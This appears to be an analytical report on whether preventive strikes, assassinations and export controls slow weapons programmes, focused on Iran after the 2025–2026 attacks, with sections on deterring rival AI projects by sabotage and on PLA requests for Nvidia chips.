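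Braut-Hegghammer's rule, which covers both cases, is that the effect of an attack depends on how far the programme has advanced. A state just starting nuclear work may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A state partway to making its own fissile material may either give up or continue, because the bomb has become both more expensive and more attractive. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild fastest, and its scientists and officials have the most to lose by stopping. She wrote in 2011 that Iran could produce the material but that its leaders did not seem to agree on building a weapon, so an attack might bring a weapon closer.

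David Allison and Tyler Bowen reach a similar conclusion in *Atomic Backfires*, a 2025 collection on failed nuclear policies. Stephen Herzog, one of its editors, summarises their argument in the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?* They argue that air strikes, cyberattacks and the killing of scientists are unlikely to end a programme if its leaders see it as protection against being overthrown, because the attack confirms that fear. This applies to Iran only if its leaders see the programme that way, and Herzog treats Iran after the strikes as a test whose result is not yet known.

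### What the strikes on Iran destroyed

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. This campaign was a limited strike in the ordinary sense. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a much wider war with many other aims, in which they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting ended in April. The presidents of the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June meant to lead to a final agreement, but fighting resumed on 7 July, and American forces were still hitting Iranian targets in November.

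The table follows Iran's production chain and draws mainly on *The status of Iran's nuclear programme*, an assessment by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank.

| Step | What the attacks did | What Iran may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Turning ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate | Probably destroyed the only plant, at Ardakan | Older stocks of yellowcake |
| Turning yellowcake into gas for centrifuges | Destroyed the only plant, at Isfahan | The option of building a secret one |
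| Making and running centrifuges | Hit many workshops and probably destroyed many of about 18,000 running machines | Nearly 4,000 machines that were not running, and perhaps undeclared ones |
| Storing highly enriched uranium | Buried most of it under the Isfahan site | Most or all of the stock |
| Turning uranium into metal | Destroyed the main plant, at Isfahan | Laboratories elsewhere |
| Testing explosives | Probably pierced a test vessel at Taleghan 2 | Experience from earlier tests |
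| Training and research | Killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists | Others whom they had trained |

The attackers also damaged Iran's other possible route to a bomb, which uses plutonium. A strike on 29 March 2026 badly damaged the plant at Khondab that made heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need, according to an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026).

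This is far more damage than Israel did in 1981 or 2007, but several of the lost plants matter only if Iran has to start again from ore. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which had already gone through milling, conversion and most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. By the separative work formula, if the waste contains 20 per cent U-235, producing 25 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium, enough for one bomb, takes about 44 kilograms of this stock and 56 units of separative work. Starting from natural uranium takes about 4,800 units, so Iran had done nearly 99 per cent of the work. The whole stock would make about ten bombs, in line with the nine or ten that ECFR cites.

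Two hundred simple centrifuges, a twentieth of the number standing idle when the bombing began, could finish the material for one bomb in about three and a half months if each did one unit of enrichment work a year. Iran would have to dig out the uranium, have enough working machines, and connect and run them without detection. It would then have to make metal, shape a core and assemble a weapon. For a state that has its material ready, these steps may well take longer than the enrichment.

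### Estimates of the delay

Within days of the June 2025 strikes, officials began to disagree about how long they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" it. A leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said on 2 July that it was one to two years, probably nearer two. CIA director John Ratcliffe said Iran would need years to rebuild several important facilities. IAEA head Rafael Grossi thought Iran could have some centrifuges running again within months.

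These statements measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Iran could need years to replace the conversion plant but months to set up a small centrifuge hall, and its uranium could be under rubble at the same time. None of the statements is an estimate of when Iran will have a bomb, which depends on a decision as well as on equipment. US intelligence agencies had told Congress in March 2025 that they did not believe Iran was building a weapon. If they were right, there was no completion date for the strikes to delay. The strikes lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb once its leaders decided to do so. The absence of an Iranian bomb in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the strikes worked.

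### What inspectors no longer know

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in Iranian facilities nearly every day. Since then they have not returned to any of the bombed sites. The agency's confidential report of 13 November 2026, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), says that inspectors cannot verify the state or location of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Because inspectors have been unable to look, the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of the uranium from peaceful use, but this is not a finding that Iran has done so.

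Grossi said in March 2026 that a significant part of Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. US intelligence agencies watch the site and, according to ECFR, say with high confidence that they could detect an attempt to retrieve it. But satellite images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic near the tunnel entrances. Iran may also have moved some of the uranium before or during the June 2025 bombing, and watching Isfahan would not reveal uranium that had already left.

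Inspectors know even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the November report, in which the agency said it did not know the plant's "exact location" or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant is in the same tunnels as the uranium. The attack prevented an inspection whose findings an attacker would normally want before deciding whether to bomb such a plant.

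Repeated attempts to restore inspectors' access have failed. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The memorandum of June 2026 provided for diluting the enriched uranium inside Iran under the agency's supervision, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections were about to restart. But Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and in September the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. By November inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, which had never been the main concern and runs on Russian fuel.

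The loss of inspections is a harm from the strikes that counts of wrecked buildings leave out. It also makes the damage harder to judge, because outsiders could not tell whether Iran had secretly replaced a conversion plant.

### Whether Iran is trying harder

Iran's refusal of inspections does not prove that it has decided to build a bomb. A government would refuse if it were hiding a weapons project, but also if it wanted something to trade in negotiations or feared that inspectors' findings would be used to choose targets. Iran itself gives the last reason. Mohammad Eslami, who runs its nuclear agency, said that Iran had built underground because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The American offer of a reward for information on nuclear sites added to this fear, and Grossi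 had to assure Iran that his inspectors would protect confidential information.

The most discussed evidence of new effort is Pickaxe Mountain, a set of tunnels deep in granite about two kilometres south of the Natanz enrichment complex. Iran announced it in 2020 as a place to assemble centrifuges, after an explosion wrecked an assembly hall at Natanz that summer. The digging therefore predates the 2025 strikes and was already a response to sabotage. Outlook India's *Trump’s Pickaxe Mountain Threat* describes a CSIS analysis of satellite images, published in September 2026. The analysis found more construction, including stronger tunnel entrances, which suggested that the site might not yet be ready for enrichment. It could neither confirm nor rule out reports that Iran had moved centrifuges there.

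As of early November 2026, neither the United States nor Israel had bombed Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's underground nuclear site, though Trump had threatened to several times. When asked in July whether Iran had moved centrifuges there, he said it might have but that this meant nothing without uranium (quoted in Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*). Centrifuges do need uranium, but his argument relies on knowing where the uranium is.

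Construction at Pickaxe Mountain shows that Iran is spending money to protect its nuclear work, but not that it intends to make a weapon there, because a government that wanted only to keep the option open would also dig. *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial hostile to Iran, reports that on 21 November 2026 Araghchi called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line". His statement is also consistent with either aim. Braut-Hegghammer's warning that an attack could speed Iran up may prove right, but the public evidence so far supports only the weaker claim that the attacks did not persuade Iran to give up.

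Recovery has been clearer in conventional weapons. Ben Ari (2026), in *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*, relays a Bloomberg report that Iran has kept or restored its missile and drone production despite months of bombing. Anonymous Western officials told Bloomberg that Iran was "well-stocked" with ballistic missiles and could quickly make more. The White House rejected the report. One of the officials said that Russia was supplying missiles, so large stocks do not prove that Iran's factories are producing them.

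If the report is right, Iran's missile industry recovered within months, while no one has shown that Iran has enriched any uranium since June 2025. Both programmes faced the same threat, so capacity probably explains the difference. Drones and missiles come from many workshops that use fairly ordinary parts, and Iran had been making them in quantity for years, whereas all its uranium passed through one conversion plant. Iran may also have put missiles first because it was fighting a war with them, or avoided enrichment because it expected the United States to bomb any new plant.

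Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted in 2012 that Iran's skilled workforce could rebuild destroyed facilities relatively quickly. They were thinking of a single round of strikes, but Iran has had to rebuild under repeated attack. An attacker can probably keep large plants out of use for as long as it continues to strike them, though this will get harder as the work moves under mountains.

### Deterring rival AI projects by sabotage

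*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI), proposes applying the threat of attack to AI. The three writers fear that a state might try to dominate the others by being first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state knows this, none should try. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

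The sabotage would start with spying and covert hacking that spoils a training run. If that failed, rivals could attack a data centre's power supply and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments make these steps clear to each other in advance, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The scheme aims to deter a project, so it could succeed without an attack. But the threat has to be believable, and that depends on the condition for a preventive attack, q × L > C. The chance that an attack would prevent the outcome (q) depends on how much a data centre resembles a reactor like Osirak.

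A strike on an AI data centre would resemble the strike on Iraq's reactor in some ways. A data centre big enough to train a frontier model needs so much electricity and cooling that satellites can find it. A Chinese company that lost its American chips would struggle to replace them under export controls, as Iraq struggled to replace its French reactor. An American company could order more chips, so the threat of a strike would weigh more heavily on China.

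But outsiders who can find a data centre cannot tell from overhead what it is running. The same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and AI has no measurement equivalent to uranium's enrichment level. Israel and France disagreed about the purpose of a reactor that foreigners visited every day. Judging the purpose of a computer program from satellite images would be much harder. The attacks that Kreps and Fuhrmann judged most successful also came early, when there was the least evidence.

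A half-trained model is also much easier to save than a reactor. Developers regularly store copies of a model during training so that they can restart after a fault. Suppose a run needs four months on 25,000 chips, and an attacker destroys the building after three. If the developer has a recent copy elsewhere and can find 12,500 similar chips, the last month of work takes two months. The attack delays the developer by one month, plus the time needed to move. Iran's uranium similarly survived the loss of the buildings around it, though Iran cannot copy uranium. To cause a longer delay, an attacker would have to destroy many data centres, including ones that serve hospitals and banks.

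A month's delay may matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons if rivals are only a few months apart. Until the developer found the fault, hackers could also cause a series of small delays without the risks of an air raid.

The greatest difference is probably the cost of the attack (C). Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 could do little to retaliate against Israel. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either would have reason to treat the bombing of its largest data centres as an act of war. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but decided against it. A government that believed the threat but still wanted the technology could spread the work out, hide it or move it underground, as Iraq and Iran did.

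## What killing leaders and scientists does to a programme

A government can also attack the people behind another state's weapons programme. It can invade the country and replace its rulers, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. It can kill the top leaders without occupying the country (regime decapitation), as the United States and Israel did in Iran in 2026. Or it can kill the programme's scientists and engineers.

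When a state kills an enemy leader without invading, the surviving elite picks the successor, whereas an invader would have a large say in who governs next. The attack has also just given that elite a strong reason to feel threatened. The effect on the weapons programme then depends largely on whether the dead leader had been driving it or holding it back.

### Iraq after the invasion

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, claiming that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, the team they sent to look for his weapons, reported in 2004 that he had ended the programme in 1991. It found no concerted effort to restart it, although it believed Saddam wanted to recover the ability to make such weapons once sanctions were lifted. The invasion therefore removed a leader who probably still wanted a bomb but had no active programme to delay.

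An occupier can at least find out what a programme contained, because its inspectors can enter every building and question every scientist. No Iraqi government since 2003 has tried to build a nuclear weapon. That fits all the explanations of why states want one, since Saddam was gone, his supporters had lost power, American troops protected the new government until 2011, and little of the old nuclear industry was left. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence before those troops withdrew.

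The mistaken American claims in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction still make American claims about weapons easier to dismiss. When President Trump said in November 2026 that Iran was looking into chemical and biological weapons, he gave no evidence, and Iran's foreign ministry compared the allegation to the ones made about Iraq, according to CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say*.

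### Libya's bargain and what other governments learned from it

Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's leader, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear programme. His government had approached Britain and the United States that March, just before the invasion of Iraq, so fear of being invaded too probably played a part. But Libya had been trying since the 1990s to escape the sanctions that followed the Lockerbie bombing, and much of its centrifuge equipment was still in crates. Qaddafi was giving up a programme that had made little progress in return for trade and better relations with powerful enemies.

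In 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion against Qaddafi, and rebels captured and killed him that October. His death had no effect on Libya's nuclear work, because none was left. The NATO campaign had more effect on governments that still had a programme. In March, soon after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 deal had been a way of disarming Libya before attacking it. The same month Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, mocked Qaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it to the West.

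Libya had assembled so little in the six years after it bought the equipment that it might well have had no bomb by 2011 even if it had continued the programme. In that case, keeping the programme would not have saved Qaddafi. Leaders who fear being overthrown may still see his fall as a reason to keep their own programmes.

North Korea has since tried to protect its leader with the weapons it built. A law it passed in 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. Outsiders cannot be sure the system would work this way, but anyone planning to kill Kim Jong-un would have to consider the possibility. In the condition for a preventive attack, the law raises C, the cost of the war. Killing a state's leaders is therefore realistic mainly when the state does not yet have a weapon, which gives such states a reason to hurry if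 they expect an attack.

### Ali Khamenei's ruling

Iran was in that position. Ali Khamenei, who became supreme leader in 1989, had issued a fatwa against nuclear weapons, a ruling under Islamic law. Salem and Gharagozlou's *Cornered and wounded, will Iran now go for a nuclear bomb?*, a CNN report from March 2026, describes him as resisting pressure within the regime to authorise a bomb, particularly after the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018. He let his engineers enrich uranium to just below weapons grade but did not let them build a weapon. Regional analysts cited in Vanguardia's *Irán debate su doctrina nuclear tras dos guerras con EU e Israel* think he hoped that uncertainty about Iran's intentions would deter an attack.

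How much the ruling restrained Iran is disputed. Isfahani (2026), in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, argues that it banned only the use of weapons of mass destruction and that Tehran falsely presented it as a ban on the bomb. Documents that Israel stole from Tehran in 2018 also show that much preparation continued after Iran had supposedly stopped. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, the managers of the Amad Plan, Iran's weapons programme at the time, held eight days of meetings in August and September 2003. They had orders to shrink the programme while keeping its staff and its ability to make a weapon. They decided to divide the work into secret research and open research that would have an innocent explanation.

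These documents are consistent with a leader who wanted the option of a bomb but was reluctant to use it. Many American officials believed Khamenei's hesitation was genuine, according to the Indian newspaper Mint's summary of a July 2026 New York Times report.

The attack of 28 February 2026 killed Khamenei. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026), the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, unanimously elected his son Mojtaba on 8 March. The elder Khamenei was 86, so Iran would probably have had a new leader within a few years anyway. The attack brought the succession forward and made the Assembly choose during a war. In peacetime it might have chosen someone else.

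### What is known about his son

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera in March that he did not know new leader Mojtaba Khamenei's religious or political position on nuclear weapons, but expected it to be close to the old policy. Khamenei's first statement, which a newsreader read on state television, did not mention the nuclear programme.

By July, US intelligence agencies had concluded that he was much more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father had been. Euronews, drawing on the same New York Times report, says the agencies relied on public statements and intercepted conversations. At the end of the Biden administration, they thought Iran was considering a primitive weapon. Now they thought the new leaders might want a thermonuclear warhead, a far more powerful and difficult design, for a long-range missile.

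The officials cautioned that most of this intelligence dates from before the war. Mojtaba had never publicly called for a bomb. The first strike badly injured him, and he has since limited his communications for fear of another. The agencies may therefore know what he thought as a private citizen but much less about his views as a leader who would have to answer for the decision.

The same officials said Iran had not resumed enrichment or work on a weapon. They said it had taken steps to preserve what was left, and they believed it had moved at least some centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) adds that Iran had sent ground forces to protect a fortified nuclear site because it feared an Israeli commando raid.

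In the later assessment that Reuters reported on 14 November, US agencies thought further strikes would be unlikely to change Iran's negotiating demands much, according to Gulf News' *Has Iran’s surviving missile arsenal changed Trump’s war calculations?*. That is a reason to doubt that more force would produce concessions, but it does not update the July judgement about the bomb.

It is also unclear how much Mojtaba decides. Isfahani notes that no independently verified photograph, recording or video of him had appeared since the attack, and believes that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, effectively ran the country during the heaviest fighting. At least one of Ali Khamenei's limits seems to have lapsed within weeks of his death. He had restricted the range of Iran's missiles to 2,000 kilometres, but on 20 March, twelve days after the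 succession, Iran fired two missiles towards the base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away. Tehran denied the launch, and commanders fighting for survival may not have cared about the old limit.

### The debate in Tehran

Iranian politicians and clerics now call openly for a nuclear bomb, which used to be a fringe position. In September 2026 a member of parliament, Hosseinali Haji-Deligani, demanded that Iran test nuclear weapons as soon as possible, and 32 former officials urged it to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at once, as Tabnak reports. In October another member said ten bills to leave the treaty were under consideration.

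On 12 November the Assembly of Experts also called for officials to examine leaving the treaty and to revise the country's defence doctrine, "in accordance with the Leader's guidance" (Tehran Times, *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*). The Assembly's call carries more weight than a bill from hardline legislators, because the Assembly chose the present leader. Ten days later, Goldberg (2026) reported in *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* that a senior general had said Islamic rulings on nuclear weapons could change.

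None of this amounts to a decision to build a bomb. Libnanews' *Iran* says that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, denied on 31 October that any new decision had changed the doctrine. It adds that no representative survey shows how many Iranians want a bomb. Two days after Rezaei's denial, the foreign ministry's spokesman called the debate real but said that the programme remained peaceful. President Masoud Pezeshkian and former president Hassan Rouhani still support that position, according to Slovo i Dilo, a Ukrainian news site summarising a New York Times report from November. Some analysts cited there suspect that the talk is partly meant to pressure Washington.

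The religious ban on nuclear weapons has become easier to lift. In early December an influential association of clerics in Qom declared Mojtaba a marja, a senior authority who can issue his own fatwas, according to Gulf News' *Unseen for nine months*. The same association had given his father that rank in 1994, five years after he took power. State television was still praising his father's fatwa in July, in Press TV's *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026). A new ruling would not release Iran from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, of which it was still a member in November.

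### Why Iran might want a bomb more and still not build it

The calls for a bomb grew louder after the strikes of June 2025 and again after those of 2026, as the security account predicts. Mohammad Ali Shabani, an analyst quoted by Vanguardia, says that Ali Khamenei's policy left Iranians suffering the consequences of a bomb they did not have. Trump encouraged this reasoning in September, when he told a Republican convention that if Iran had a nuclear weapon, he would be phoning its leader to ask how he could help instead of bombing him.

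But the threat is only part of the explanation. Ali Khamenei did not publicly reverse his policy in the eight months between the June strikes and his death. And if the Americans were right about his son Mojtaba, the son was keener on a bomb than his father even before the war, when both men faced the same enemies. This is only weak support for Hymans's view that it matters who leads, because Mojtaba held no government office then, and a risky policy is easier to favour in private than to order.

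Etel Solingen's theory of ruling coalitions fits about as well. Salem and Gharagozlou describe the Revolutionary Guards increasing their control and bringing hardline commanders back from retirement. The American naval blockade has also weakened the groups that depend on foreign trade, which under her theory are the most likely to oppose a bomb.

Experts disagree about whether the danger of further attacks still restrains Iran. Sina Azodi, who wrote *Iran and the Bomb*, told CNN that Iran had held back partly for fear of an American or Israeli attack, and that this reason disappeared when they attacked anyway. Two former Iranian diplomats think the danger remains. Kourosh Ahmadi warns that the risk of strikes could rise until Iran has a working bomb, and Hossein Mousavian argues that leaving the treaty to build one could expose the country before it had a credible deterrent. The diplomats'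 case looks stronger as long as the United States can strike again. In November, American forces in the region could have begun a new offensive within two to four days of an order, according to CBS News.

The capacity account predicts that killing a leader hardly changes a programme's pace. Iran is a poor test of this prediction because the same enemies had already bombed its plants and killed its scientists. Its centrifuges would sit idle if its leader was undecided, if it lacked a conversion plant or if it feared another raid, so idle centrifuges would not show which of these was the cause.

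On balance, the attacks could still make an Iranian bomb more likely, as the earlier formula for a state's chance of getting a weapon shows. Suppose, using invented figures, that before the attacks Iran had a 10 per cent chance of deciding to build a bomb and a 90 per cent chance of finishing it once it had decided. Its overall chance would have been 9 per cent. If the attacks cut the chance of finishing to 30 per cent but the killing and the succession raised the chance of a decision to 40 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 12 per cent.

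Killing officials can also make a secret project harder to run. An Israeli strike killed Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, on 18 March, and by late November Iran still had not permanently replaced him, according to UA.News' *Iran sets condition for IAEA nuclear inspections*. Mojtaba had ordered reforms to an intelligence system whose failures had helped Israel find its targets. Until Iran fixes those failures, its leaders have to assume that Israel would learn of an order to build a bomb.

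### Attacks on scientists since 1944

Attacks on scientists go back to the Second World War. In December 1944 American intelligence sent an agent, Moe Berg, to a lecture in Zurich by the German physicist Werner Heisenberg. Berg carried a pistol and had instructions to shoot Heisenberg if Germany seemed close to a bomb. He didn't shoot, and the Allies later learned that Germany had been nowhere near one. If Berg had killed Heisenberg, the assassination might have become famous as a success even though it would have prevented nothing.

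Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, two political scientists, have collected nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which a state tried to stop a rival's weapons of mass destruction by capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists. They report in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* that at least four countries have targeted scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel have allegedly done so most often, and the most frequent targets since 1950 have been scientists working for Egypt, Iran and Iraq.

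Jordan and Whitlark conclude that such attacks may delay a programme but are unlikely to destroy it, and could make the government want nuclear weapons more. Their total includes kidnappings and threats as well as murders, so it is hard to use it to measure the effect of killing alone. Many of the targeted programmes also faced sanctions, sabotage or air raids, so it is hard to tell which measure caused a delay.

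Threats have probably worked best against foreigners, who lose only a contract by leaving. In the early 1960s Israel's intelligence service sent letter bombs to German engineers who were building rockets for Egypt. Most of them left within a few years, partly because West Germany offered them jobs at home. In 1980 the service allegedly bombed the home of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, and his company's offices, to warn Europeans against working for Iraq. Most of Iran's nuclear scientists are Iranians, who would have to give up their careers or their country to leave the programme.

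In *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (2012), William Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, expected little from the early attacks on Iranian scientists. He thought assassination might delay a weapons programme and let the attacker deny responsibility, but would also risk retaliation, damage diplomacy, and make it harder for inspectors to monitor a secret programme. In 2025 Israel gave up deniability by announcing that it had killed Iranian scientists.

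Some of the costs he listed followed the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head of the Amad Plan, in November 2020. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 per cent and threatened to restrict inspections. The bill was already before parliament, so the killing probably hastened the law more than caused it. By April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and inspectors can no longer account for its stock of uranium enriched to that level.

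### The experts killed in June 2025

More Iranian scientists were killed in the 12 days of fighting in June 2025 than in all the years before. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by David Albright, identified 19 dead, 11 of them on a list that the Israeli military had published. The Institute counts six Iranian weapons scientists killed before that war. Jordan and Whitlark count ten since 2007, probably because they include people from the wider nuclear programme.

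Those 11 are the strongest evidence that the killings damaged Iran's ability to build a bomb. All had worked for or with SPND, the defence research organisation that took over from the Amad Plan, and six had been senior managers there. Nine had worked on the Amad Plan itself. The table shows their fields, and some of the 11 appear in more than one row.

| Expertise | Scientists, out of 11 |
|---|---|
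| Explosives, including setting off a charge at many points at once | 6 |
| Neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction | 4 |
| Diagnostics for testing weapon components | 4 |
| Computer codes and simulation | at least 3 |
| Ballistic missiles | 3 |
| Centrifuge theory | 2 |
| Buying equipment abroad | 2 |
| Nuclear propulsion for submarines | 2 |

Most of this skill concerns the bomb itself rather than enrichment, so the killings should have made it harder for Iran to turn uranium into a weapon but done little to stop it from enriching more.

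The other eight deaths are weaker evidence. The Institute found no sign that any of the eight had worked for the Amad Plan or SPND, though information about them is scarce. One was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list. Another, a specialist in AI, may have died only because a building across the street exploded.

The Institute gives several reasons to expect a slow recovery. The dead were 60 years old on average and had management experience that takes decades to acquire. Iran kept the programme so secret that perhaps only a few people knew how all the parts of a weapon fitted together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the programme's archive in Tehran, so replacements for the dead may have fewer records to work from. During the war, Israel threatened many other scientists through social media and offered rewards to informants, so anyone who joins a secret project now has to fear being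 killed in an air strike or informed on by colleagues.

### Few experts in a large workforce

Iranian officials replied that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. Jordan and Whitlark note that thousands more may be working in Iran. Out of 2,000 people, 11 deaths are a loss of about half of one per cent.

That comparison understates the loss if only a few people hold each essential skill. Suppose that a bomb requires m separate skills, that n people have each one, and that an attacker kills a share f of them at random. The chance that at least one skill disappears completely is

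1 − (1 − fⁿ)ᵐ

If a programme depends on ten skills, with three experts in each, and each expert has a 50 per cent chance of being killed, the chance that at least one skill loses all its experts is about 74 per cent. With six experts in each skill, it falls to about 15 per cent. These numbers of skills and experts are invented, and a well-informed attacker would do more damage by targeting everyone who shares a skill. But the example shows why the number of physicists Iran has matters less than the number who have, for example, built and tested a neutron initiator.

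Iran seems to have prepared for the loss of its scientists. At the meetings in 2003, Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, who was killed in 2025, urged his colleagues to document all their work, and Masoud Alimohammadi, who was assassinated in 2010, wanted to keep their best staff in scientific work with a clearly defined framework. Ten of the 11 people on the Israeli list held university posts, and Tehranchi alone supervised dozens of theses. The Institute describes the universities as a pool from which the secret programme could recruit.

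Former students will have learned much of the physics and some of the laboratory skill. They are less likely to have learned how to combine the parts into a weapon, because that work was secret and Iran never completed it. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five professors, said that recovery would take time but that Iran could replace them. That is more believable than the claim that hundreds of replacements are ready.

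Even a skill that disappears completely can be learned again. The American laboratory at Los Alamos opened in 1943, when nobody had built an atomic bomb, and tested one 27 months later. It had an extraordinary staff and a huge budget, but it had to discover much that is now in textbooks. Replacing 11 people who left students and records behind should take less time than starting from nothing, unless fear keeps the best candidates away or the hunt for informers turns the scientists against each other.

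Whether the loss delays a bomb also depends on how soon Iran could have enough enriched uranium. Suppose the killings lengthened the design work from 12 months to 21. If Iran needs two years to recover its uranium and finish enriching it, the design would still be ready first, and the killings would cause no delay. If it could have the material in four months, the killings would delay the bomb by nine months. The strikes that buried the uranium may therefore have reduced the delay caused by the killings.

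## Whether chip controls reach the weapons builder

A chip ban restricts a whole country's supply, but a weapons laboratory may need only a few dozen chips, which it can probably buy as long as some get through. Whether US controls slow China's weapons programmes therefore depends on how many chips China's military wants, how many reach the country despite the ban, and how far the military relies on civilian companies that need many more.

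### What the PLA has asked for

PLA units publish many of their requests for bids, and some name the American chip they want. The largest study of these records is *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. WireScreen analyst John Costello examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found that more than 540 named a particular AI chip. The table gives his counts for four Nvidia models.

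| Chip | Records naming it | When Nvidia could sell it in China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Until October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Never |
| H800 | 17 | Until October 2023 |

The A100 count includes requests from before the ban, so it is a poor guide to how well the ban worked. The H100 count is better evidence, because Washington restricted that chip before Nvidia had shipped it in quantity. American companies almost certainly could not legally supply an H100 to any unit that requested one.

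Nearly every branch of the PLA sought Nvidia chips. In January 2024, a cyber unit sought four servers with A100s and required them to run a password-cracking program. The buyers also included units that simulate nuclear explosions, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). The largest contract that WireScreen documented was for a cluster of 474 computers, which the National University of Defense Technology bought for 396 million yuan (about $55 million). The university has been on the US Entity List since 2015.

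Costello also found that, because of the controls, some tenders failed, suppliers ran short and buying became more expensive. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which develops supercomputers for the PLA, had to revise and reissue some requests. Costello told The New York Times that the military lowered some of its technical requirements and took about a year to adapt. This is one of the few public estimates of how long chip controls have delayed a military buyer, but the delay was in buying chips, and nobody has shown that it delayed any weapon.

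WireScreen's claim that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips goes further than its evidence. Its records show the PLA requesting chips, and The New York Times notes that some also show a supplier agreeing to provide them, but none shows the final delivery. The claim has some outside support in one case. In 2022 a company called Sitonholy won a contract to supply accelerators to a PLA cyber unit, and The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that the Commerce Department sanctioned the company in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. But the records don't show whether Sitonholy fulfilled the contract. WireScreen also has a commercial interest in showing that its data reveal something alarming.

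Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have independently examined thousands of the PLA's AI-related requests. Hundreds of requests made between 2023 and 2026 were for advanced American-designed AI hardware, according to McFaul and Bresnick (2026) in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s so it could use two Chinese language models in research on electromagnetic and infrared characterisation, which probably means how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. Together, sixteen H100s have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and needs 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the laboratory would have had plenty of memory to adapt the models as well as run them.

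Another request, from July 2025, was for a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick suggest this could be useful for modelling weapons. But the H20 would be an odd choice for physics, since it performs about a tenth as many 64-bit operations a second as the older A100. The unit may have wanted it to run AI models.

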